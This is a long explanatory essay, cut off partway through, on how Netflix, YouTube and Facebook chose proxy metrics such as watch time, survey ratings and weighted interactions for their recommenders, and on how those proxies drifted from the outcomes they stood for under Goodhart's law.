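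In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 of the company's past tests to estimate how much the north star would have gained if Netflix had decided launches by a new proxy instead of the old one. The new proxy did better, so Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This is much stronger support than a general belief that viewing is good for retention, but it only covers changes like those Netflix had already tried. The link could be weaker for a very different kind of feed.

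Another option is to combine the proxy with the real goal. In simulations for *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), a blended measure led to better launch decisions than either measure alone. Larger tests did little to improve decisions based on the proxy alone, because more data doesn't strengthen a weak link between the proxy and the goal. The paper then applied the method to 15 Netflix tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal. Pan and colleagues would treat plays as one component of a proxy.

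Netflix apparently doesn't value every hour of viewing equally. According to former employees in a press report quoted by the newsletter Normcore Tech, it judged whether a show was worth its cost using a measure that gave more weight to viewing by new subscribers and those at risk of cancelling. This measure guided spending on shows, but the report doesn't say it also guided the ranking.

The gains from this work are now small. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranking system built on a large language model. Its training gives more weight to behaviour that seems to lead members to return or to explore more of the catalogue. Other rewards shift attention between films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business objectives, so the system isn't trained only to satisfy members. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, it raised the company's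 core online metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain over an older system that Netflix had tuned for many years.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined effect of many changes to the recommender. For 60 days in early 2025, some of 8.5 million subscribers kept an old version while the rest received every update, including changes to how much plays, viewing time and thumbs counted in the reward. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. Members gave 0.57% more thumbs-up in total, but the share of plays that received one fell slightly. The researchers think this is probably because better recommendations led people to start extra titles that they liked a little less. Plays and thumbs can't show whether an evening with those extra titles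 is better than one with less television.

### Viewing as the public measure, and as a source of income

In April 2024 Netflix told shareholders that it would stop reporting quarterly subscriber numbers from 2025 and put more emphasis on engagement. It described time spent on the service as its best proxy for customer satisfaction. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had relied on viewing because retention was too hard to measure in a test, and now Netflix was asking outsiders to judge the company by viewing time too. It counted 97 billion hours of viewing in the first half of 2026. Without regular subscriber numbers, outsiders find it harder to check whether more viewing still comes with more subscribers.

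Netflix's revenue has also changed. The 2015 argument assumed that all revenue came from fees, which stopped being entirely true in November 2022, when Netflix introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements. When a member pays a flat fee for a service without advertisements, an extra hour of viewing earns Netflix nothing unless it helps keep them subscribed. On the cheaper plan, the extra hour also gives Netflix more advertising to sell. Viewing time, once a proxy for retention, now brings in some money directly, whether or not the member is glad to have watched.

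That gives Netflix a reason to favour longer viewing, but it isn't evidence that the company has changed its ranking to encourage it. GenRec does use a member's subscription plan as an input, but as with TikTok's signals, an input can improve predictions without being something the system is rewarded for.

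## What happened when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and then added surveys?

Netflix turned to viewing time because retention was too hard to measure in a test. YouTube adopted the same proxy in 2012 because its recommender had been maximizing clicks, and the engineers didn't like what viewers were getting as a result.

### What maximizing views produced

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in 2011, the company measured its success by video views. That year it launched a machine-learning system to maximize them, and views rose sharply. In an interview with Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld, Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster that would push the product very fast in whatever direction the company pointed it.

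The engineers then looked at whole visits and found that some with many views seemed to have been the worst for the viewer. One person searching for a boxing match clicked on a thumbnail of the fight and got a video of someone talking about it. They clicked on four videos before reaching the footage. Each click counted as a view, so the system scored higher by showing this person the wrong videos first than it would have by showing them the match at once.

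Some uploaders had learned to exploit this. The best known in early 2012 were the "reply girls", who posted videos labelled as responses to popular ones. According to the Daily Dot, they used thumbnails that prominently showed their breasts and tags that tricked YouTube's software into featuring the videos, which often had little to do with the originals. The Daily Dot also reported a complaint from the owners of Yogscast, a gaming channel, that they were losing views and money because of reply girls. Many Yogscast videos told a continuing story, and viewers could no longer easily find the next part in the list of related videos.

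### The switch of 2012

In March 2012 YouTube announced, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that time watched would become the leading signal for its suggestions, though clicks would still count. Until then the system had relied on clicks, which the company likened to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. The new ranking took effect on 14 March according to the Daily Dot, or on 15 March according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which drew on an interview with Goodrow. In October YouTube extended the change to search results, which it announced in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*.

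YouTube set out its reasons that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It argued that people who watched more were probably happier with what they had found, and that more watching would give creators more engaged audiences and YouTube's partners more chances to earn money. YouTube also wanted to become "the most important media in more people's lives", and noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day. Watch time was therefore both a proxy for satisfaction and something the company wanted for its own sake.

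Accounts differ on what prompted the switch. Goodrow told WNYC Studios in 2012 that it was not just a reaction to the reply girls and that his team had been working on it since 2011. Another YouTube executive, Laura Lee, told an advertising conference that it came out of brainstorming about how to stop creators gaming the system, according to Digital Trends' *YouTube's 'Time Watched' signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a commentary summarizing a book by the investor John Doerr, says Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose watch time as the goal, which supports his timeline. The case against clicks therefore seems to predate the reply girls, though they may have made the change more urgent.

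Views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators phoned to say something on YouTube was broken, and one who had been making misleading videos told Goodrow he would have to go back to work to pay his mortgage. But the number of people visiting the site didn't fall, and they watched for longer. Goodrow told Tandon the rise in watch time was the second largest in YouTube's history, and that most videos with misleading thumbnails began to disappear.

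Business Insider also cites a rise in average watch time, from one minute the year before to four minutes by May. If this is time per view, part of the rise came from losing short views, which raises the average even if nobody watches more. That part is small, because losing a fifth of views would have raised a one-minute average only to 75 seconds, even if those views had lasted no time at all. The rest of the increase came from longer viewing, though much else on the site had also changed over the year.

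The change hurt the reply girls without removing them. Alejandra Gaitan, the best known of them, told the Daily Dot that her videos still appeared beside popular ones, but for one to five hours instead of one or two days. Presumably the system had to show a new video for a while before it could detect that viewers were leaving early.

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time clearly passes the effect test. The company changed the objective on a known date, and views fell by a fifth while viewing time rose, though most of the figures come from the company itself.

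### A billion hours a day

In the autumn of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The Information reports that this meant a tenfold increase, to a total equal to about 20% of the time people spent watching television. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

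YouTube was a third of the way to its target when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014. It reached the target in October 2016, according to a 2019 Bloomberg investigation (published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*). Goodrow (2017) announced the milestone the following February in *You know what's cool?*. The rise may have been somewhat less than tenfold, since YouTube's August 2012 figure was just over 4 billion hours a month, or more than 130 million a day.

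Silicon Republic's *YouTube confirms users watch 1bn hours of video a day* (2017) reported that YouTube credited the growth in viewing to its use of AI to recommend videos. Recommendations did rise from 40% of watch time in early 2014 to 70% in 2017. But phones also gave people many more occasions to watch, and Tandon's article says that viewing on mobile devices had doubled in a year. The effect of the objective is much harder to separate from other causes over four years than it was on one day in March 2012.

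Shishir Mehrotra, who led the team that made the switch to watch time, later described the target of a billion hours a day in a clip used in Masters of Scale's *How to find — and keep — true North*. He said everyone at Google could understand the target and use it to make decisions, but it had an "obvious flaw" because it didn't show whether watching that much YouTube was good for people.

### Teaching a model to predict minutes

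In 2015 YouTube began using a new recommender built on neural networks, software that learns patterns through many layers of simple calculations. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* how they trained the recommender's ranking model to predict watch time.

YouTube's engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or a no, such as whether a user will click. It works with odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, the odds of a click are 50 ÷ 950, about 0.053. A model trained in the ordinary way would rank videos by those odds.

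The engineers kept the method but changed how much each example counts in training. An impression, meaning one showing of a video to one user, has a weight of 1 if the user doesn't click. If the user does click, its weight is the time they spent watching. For a video with N impressions and k clicks, where the viewers who clicked watched for T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ minutes, the model learns

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ (N − k).

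The odds are the total time watched divided by the number of impressions without a click, N − k. Expected watch time per impression is the same total divided by all N impressions. When few people click, N − k is almost N, so the odds are close to the expected watch time.

In this invented example, YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 100 |
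| Average time watched after a click | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Total time watched | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 50 ÷ 950 = 0.053 | 100 ÷ 900 = 0.111 |
| Odds weighted by watch time | 200 ÷ 950 = 0.21 | 50 ÷ 900 = 0.056 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.20 | 0.05 |

B is the kind of video where someone sits in a living room and talks about the fight. Ranking by clicks would put it first, with twice the odds of A, but ranking by watch time puts A first by almost four to one.

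The weighted odds are too high by about 5% for A and 11% for B. The error grows with the click rate, so the shortcut still slightly favours clickable videos. A video that half of users clicked would get double its true value. The real model estimates the odds from features of the user and the video, rather than keeping a separate tally for each video.

The formula doesn't measure whether the 50 people who watched A were glad they had. It also ignores how many minutes a viewer needed. Watching twenty minutes of a rambling forty-minute video counts almost seven times as much as watching all of a three-minute lesson on tying a tie. Some creators responded by making their videos longer, while others made theirs shorter so that viewers would finish them. In August 2012, YouTube told both groups that their tactic wouldn't necessarily help, because YouTube was trying to lengthen the whole viewing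 session, including whatever people watched next. The regression counts minutes from a single impression, which is itself a proxy for session length.

When Covington presented the paper at a conference in March 2017, someone asked how the engineers decided what to aim for. He called it "kind of a product decision", meaning that another division told the engineers which metric to raise. "So it's not really left up to us," he said.

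### Asking viewers what they thought

Jim McFadden, a software engineer who had worked at YouTube since 2011, watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good. He noticed that nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he had liked it. He worried that too many people felt they were wasting hours each night on sports highlights and makeup tutorials.

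*YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users*, published by Arab News in late 2017, reports that YouTube began using a continuing survey that January to find and promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. The company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best". YouTube's system also put less emphasis on thumbs-up and thumbs-down than before, because people use those buttons with different intentions.

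In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (September 2021), Goodrow described a later version. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and the time they spent on it counts as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. YouTube also asks why they gave a high or low rating.

Most views never get a rating, so engineers trained a model on the survey answers to predict what everyone else would say. They hold back some answers from training to check the predictions. In 2019 YouTube said it received "millions" of responses a week. Its last public count of views before 2015 was 4 billion a day, in 2012. At that rate, even 10 million responses a week would cover only one in 2,800 views, so YouTube relies on predicted answers for almost all of them.

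Suppose the models predict that someone would watch 20 minutes of celebrity gossip, with a 30% chance of rating it four or five stars, or 10 minutes of a cookery lesson, with an 80% chance. The gossip scores twice as high on watch time. If the system multiplies minutes by the chance of a high rating, the lesson scores higher, with 8 valued minutes to the gossip's 6. Goodrow didn't explain whether YouTube combines the two this way, but a calculation like this would let survey responses outweigh watch time.

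The check against held-back answers shows whether the model can predict what people who fill in surveys will say, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel the same. A sincere five-star rating also doesn't mean that a video is accurate. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that viewers report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things", including videos claiming that the moon landings never happened. When viewers report satisfaction with such videos, the survey makes the videos spread further. YouTube has dealt with this mostly by demoting some kinds of video regardless of how satisfied their viewers are.

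Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, describe two more weaknesses. Fans tend to give glowing answers about their favourite stars, and the five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Viewers can also act together to punish a video, as they did when they mass-disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 in protest at the company's policies. Surveys reduce the reward for wasting people's time, but they add new ways for the measure to fail.

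### Many predictions and two new metrics

Once YouTube had both behaviour and survey answers to predict, it needed a ranking system that could handle several goals at once. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes one for the videos that YouTube suggests while a viewer is watching another. The system predicts signs of engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes. It combines these predictions into one score because, the researchers argue, no single behaviour reflects a video's true usefulness to the viewer.

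The predictions can conflict, since a person may click on videos they won't like. Separate models for each prediction would not share what they learned, while a single shared model could make some predictions less accurate. The researchers used a set of small networks called experts, and each prediction task learned how much to draw on each expert. They also corrected for selection bias. People often click on the top video partly because it is at the top, and a model that treats those clicks purely as signs of interest will keep putting the same videos there.

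Even with this engineering, someone has to decide how much a minute of viewing should count relative to a like when combining the predictions into a score, as with TikTok's value weights.

Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that over the previous two years YouTube had introduced two new metrics for running the company. One was total time on YouTube, including time spent reading and posting comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said that both metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. But YouTube had not yet settled how "quality watch time" worked. It declined to discuss the new metrics or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

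### Where YouTube and the press disagree

YouTube's own statements are hard to reconcile. Its engineers dated the survey-based change to January 2017. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had altered its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The Bloomberg investigation quotes a spokeswoman as saying that in late 2016 the company added a measure of "social responsibility", based partly on shares, likes and dislikes, and that since 2017 it had used a metric called "responsibility", which included survey answers. A gradual launch could explain the different dates. The different labels are harder to explain, because a like is almost no evidence of responsibility, though it is some evidence of satisfaction.

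The larger dispute is over how much changed. The 2017 Arab News report said that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time. Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees and concluded that the company's leaders had been unable or unwilling to act on warnings about false and extreme videos for fear of reducing engagement. One former senior manager said that staff had been "so in the weeds trying to hit our goals" that they may never have looked up. YouTube's spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above all else and said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems.

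Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and people who have left a company often have grievances, but they described one episode in specific terms. For at least a year, YouTube's engineers worked on a plan to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no ads. Wojcicki presented it to Google's leaders in October 2017, nine months after the survey-based change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned it down, partly because he thought it could make "filter bubbles" worse, according to two people familiar with the exchange. If this account is right, YouTube was still planning to pay creators for watch time after it had begun asking viewers which videos they valued.

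### What YouTube says it optimizes now

Goodrow's 2021 explanation was still on YouTube's site in May 2026. He wrote that the system learns from more than 80 billion signals, including clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, to predict what viewers will find satisfying. The importance of each depends on the viewer. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate at one or two stars, their shares count for little. Goodrow told creators in Tubefilter (2021) that the system might rely on minutes watched for one viewer and on the percentage of each video watched for another.

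For this reason, Goodrow wrote, the system doesn't follow "a set formula". That doesn't rule out the kind of score Zhao and colleagues described. If someone shares everything, that changes what a share predicts about their satisfaction, but the company could still give satisfaction the same weight for everyone. Goodrow gave no weights and didn't name the top-level metric that decides launches.

YouTube's advice to creators is vaguer. In an April 2026 version of its *YouTube performance FAQ and troubleshooting*, the company said that a new title or thumbnail can change a video's performance because its systems respond to how viewers interact with the video. It also warned creators against deceptive or sensational thumbnails, fourteen years after it stopped ranking mainly by clicks. YouTube says it aims for satisfaction and uses watch time as one of several signals, but outsiders can't tell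 how much watch time still counts.

### Did YouTube get what it wanted?

The switch to watch time achieved some of YouTube's aims. The company wanted fewer misleading videos and more viewing, and got both. It also wanted happier viewers, but its own engineers came to doubt that watch time was a good proxy for that. In 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal," recalling nights when he had stayed up watching random videos. YouTube also surveyed millions of people, which it wouldn't have needed to do if watch time had already measured what they valued.

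Recommending videos by their predicted watch time didn't fully maximize YouTube's total watch time. In 2015 the company noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Goodrow reports that demoting this kind of content raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. One possible reason is that a model trained on minutes per impression accounts for the ten minutes someone spends on a tabloid clip, but not the visits they skip later because the homepage looks low-quality.

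Evidence on whether the objective favoured extreme videos is mixed. Bloomberg reported that around early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, as if they were an official category, and found that the category ranked with music, sports and gaming in engagement. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube had seen no evidence that videos close to breaking its rules were more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views than other videos on the subject. Both could be true, since a category can attract a large total audience through a few popular channels while its typical video does badly.

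People still regretted watching some YouTube videos after the company added surveys. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers in 91 countries reported 3,362 such videos to the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* emphasizes that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That figure alone is weak evidence against the recommender, because recommendations already supplied about 70% of watch time in 2017. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project about regret, so their reports can't show how common it is. YouTube could answer that by publishing how the share of high ratings in its surveys has changed since 2017. When it made the 2017 change, it released no satisfaction data about individual videos.

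## What did Facebook get from ranking for "meaningful social interactions"?

YouTube's engineers tried to improve on watch time by asking viewers which videos they valued. In January 2018, Facebook instead told users that it would rank its main feed, the News Feed, to encourage interactions between people, even if they spent less time there. It called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know far more about this change than about most others because the documents that Frances Haugen leaked cover it in detail. Haugen traces many of the company's problems to the change, according to Emerging Tech Brew's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen points to 2018 algorithm overhaul as key problem* (2021).

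### Why Facebook changed the goal

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped that. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never established why activity had fallen, but their best guess was that video and other professionally made material was partly responsible.

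Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the public a different reason when he announced the change on 11 January 2018. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with one another. He said product teams would move from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018), and he expected time on Facebook and some kinds of engagement to fall. Less than three weeks later, Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018) reported that time spent had dropped by roughly 5%, though earlier changes to the feed may explain much of the drop.

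Both reasons may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But a recovery in comments would solve Facebook's business problem without showing whether anyone felt better.

### The price of a comment

The News Feed team adopted the goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to choose the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's October 2021 article for CNN Business, describes an internal note on how the team chose them. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. The weights therefore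 partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which was the business problem. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society thought the research was limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

The note gives the points for the first half of 2018. Facebook could then multiply them by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

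| Interaction | Points | Same group (× 0.5) | Strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

The two accounts agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words.

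If ten strangers quarrel under a post and each writes a one-sentence comment, the post earns 90 points. Matching that would take likes from 90 friends, assuming a friend's interactions count in full. Facebook's own survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet on these numbers, a stranger's comment was worth almost a third as much as a friend's, while a comment of about a sentence was worth thirty times as much as a like from the same person.

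Facebook used these points to judge how well the feed was doing, and its ranking system favoured posts predicted to earn them. Some other weights had little to do with how meaningful an interaction was. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook often set very high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could reach 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

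### More interaction, worse feeds

In tests in August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019, revenue rose too. So the new objective did much of what the business wanted. It is less clear whether Facebook sacrificed time spent on the platform, as Zuckerberg had announced. Hagey and Horwitz report that this time fell as predicted, but the 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains.

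The evidence that people's experience improved is weaker. One memo found that users considered content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and that content from close connections was more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Facebook adjusted quickly where MSI hurt growth. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook seems to have kept deciding such questions by their effect on daily use, and to have valued meaningful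 interaction as long as it raised daily use.

### What publishers and parties learned to post

An employee foresaw one problem before the launch, asking colleagues in late 2017 whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like would fill feeds with more "controversial than agreeable content". In the employee's example, given in an October 2021 news report copied on the Brazilian site Canal Meio, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would draw angry faces and so reach many more people. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts written to attract reactions.

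In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that divisive posts were doing better than others. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its news videos and articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

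Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. Divisive publishers also didn't all gain traffic. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46%, while ABC News lost 12%. But Facebook's own data partly supported Peretti. In November 2018 a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that MSI caused the pattern, but it would have given a publisher who read the figures a reason to provoke people.

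Political parties said they had adapted to the algorithm change. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from posting equal shares of positive and negative content to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policies to suit the platform.

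Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and the Polish figure is the team's estimate, not a count of posts. But these parties were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on them, and the complaints came from several countries. Some outside evidence supports the complaints. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages.

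### Angry faces and chains of reshares

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed the employee's fear when they found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A study that November found that "haha" and "wow" reactions were also more frequent on such posts than on other posts about politics and health. People didn't always use the angry face to ask for similar posts. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face instead. But a researcher pointed out in December 2019 that Facebook treated each angry face as evidence that the person wanted similar posts, and gave it the weight of four likes.

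Facebook raised the weight of all five new reactions, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out in response to some press coverage that gave the impression it had singled out anger. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each "angry" or "love", angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. But they were unevenly spread, so the weight on anger had almost no effect on most posts except those that enraged many people, where the effect was large. Those posts were also the most likely to be false or toxic.

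Reshares caused a similar problem. Part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A rumour could therefore rank high for one user because it was likely to start arguments among people that user had never met. Internal researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Their doubts were about the kinds of posts such a prediction rewards, so a more accurate model would not have resolved them.

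Facebook also had rules for pushing harmful posts down, but these could fail on the posts that the formula favoured most. If the software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

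### How the weights came down

Facebook said publicly in 2017 that reactions would count "a little more than Likes", as quoted by Social Media Today. The internal weights were as follows.

| Date | Weight of an emoji reaction, where a like is 1 |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 5 for every reaction |
| Later in 2018 | 4 for every reaction |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 for every reaction |
| From September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 1 for "haha" and "wow", 2 for "love" and "care" |

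Accounts differ on whether "sad" ended at 1 or 2. Metz puts the planned date of the last change at around 1 October.

Facebook's first remedy, introduced in April 2019, was a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger without changing the reaction weights. The documents don't show how widely Facebook used it or what effects it had. By July, staff were proposing to cut the weights of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four because they seemed safer. At the last minute, managers rejected a plan to extend such measures worldwide. When Facebook decided in January 2020 to lower the weights, it kept them equal. A staff member explained that "the voice of caution won out", because the company was reluctant to judge the value of different emotions. But equal weights were also a judgement, since they made an angry reaction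 count as much towards spreading a post as a loving one.

Further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. In July 2020 the staff working on the proposal asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", and settled on 0. After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. According to one document, users were as active as before.

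The press accounts don't give the size of these effects. Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes, at the same time, so the zero weight may not have caused all of the effects. Still, if activity held steady, Facebook could have made this change much sooner with little downside. Its own staff had been proposing it for more than a year.

The reports connect Zuckerberg personally with the decision on reshares, but not with the one on emojis. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Tests then showed that false content spread less when Facebook reduced downstream MSI for political and health posts, and the company made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg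 to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook "could go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was hard to meet because Facebook had included the downstream term expecting it to increase comments and shares. Removing it would probably lower MSI even if the lost interactions were mostly quarrels. The company was using the disputed measure to decide whether to repair it. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that would give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

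### The feed and the country

Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had tested various versions of MSI before launch, and that the goal was to "improve people's experience by prioritizing posts that inspire interactions between family and friends". A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests, at different strengths, on a subset of users. Such tests can show how people respond to a new ranking of existing posts. They are much worse at predicting what publishers and political parties will do, because these groups have little reason to change their posts for a feed that only some users have. Much of the harm that insiders later described came from how publishers and parties responded to the change.

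In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook employee who had worked on similar problems says that many of the leaked documents are casual posts by people who had no part in the decisions, and that the missing names make it hard to tell whose statements matter. This is a good reason to discount an employee's comment that Facebook polarized their mother, but a weaker reason to discount a table of weights or a launch announcement.

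The documents are good evidence of what Facebook rewarded, reasonable evidence of what filled the feed as a result, and poor evidence that the change made whole societies more divided. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from 2021, argues that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that polarization has fallen in some countries where many people use such sites. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause, but it doesn't rule out that MSI made an existing problem somewhat worse. The memo also concedes that people became more likely to see posts from a relative or old classmate with extreme views.

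In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, the economist Shaw later tested part of this with Meta's data on how Americans engaged with news between 2017 and 2019. Engagement shifted towards less reliable outlets when the update arrived, after months in which the gap in engagement between reliable and less reliable outlets had been stable. The shift is more striking because Mosseri had announced a separate change to favour trusted news sources in the same month (*News Feed FYI*, 2018). Shaw attributes the shift to homophily, the tendency of people's connections to share their views, which the update strengthened by favouring posts from closer contacts. For each 1% rise in homophily, the extra engagement that unreliable articles got over reliable ones grew by 0.41%, and people's tendency to engage with news from their own side, once they had seen it, grew by 0.46%.

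The evidence for the timing is stronger than the evidence for Shaw's explanation. Shaw assumes that the update affected news sharing only by changing who saw whose posts, but the same update also began rewarding comments and reactions heavily, which alone could have favoured divisive news. Shaw also assumes that people's underlying beliefs stayed the same, so the result concerns what they did with the news, not what they thought. One of the experiments during the 2020 election, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshares amplified political news without detectably changing beliefs or opinions.

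## Why does a proxy drift from the outcome it stands for?

Facebook used comment counts to measure meaningful contact between people, and YouTube used clicks to measure whether viewers found videos worth watching. Both companies raised their counts and then found that the outcomes they wanted had not improved as much. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the more familiar version, about measures that become targets, to Strathern (1997).

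*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that make a proxy drift from its outcome: selection on noise, extreme values, acting on something that doesn't cause the outcome, and gaming by other people. These often occur together but call for different remedies.

### Selection on noise

Every proxy contains some error, so when a system puts the highest-scoring video first, that video tends to be good but also scored higher than it should be. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart.

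Write the proxy as P = V + N, where V is the video's true value and N is noise. Suppose V and N are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A video scores 3. Because V and N have the same distribution, neither is likely to have supplied more of the 3 than the other, so

E[V | P = 3] = E[N | P = 3].

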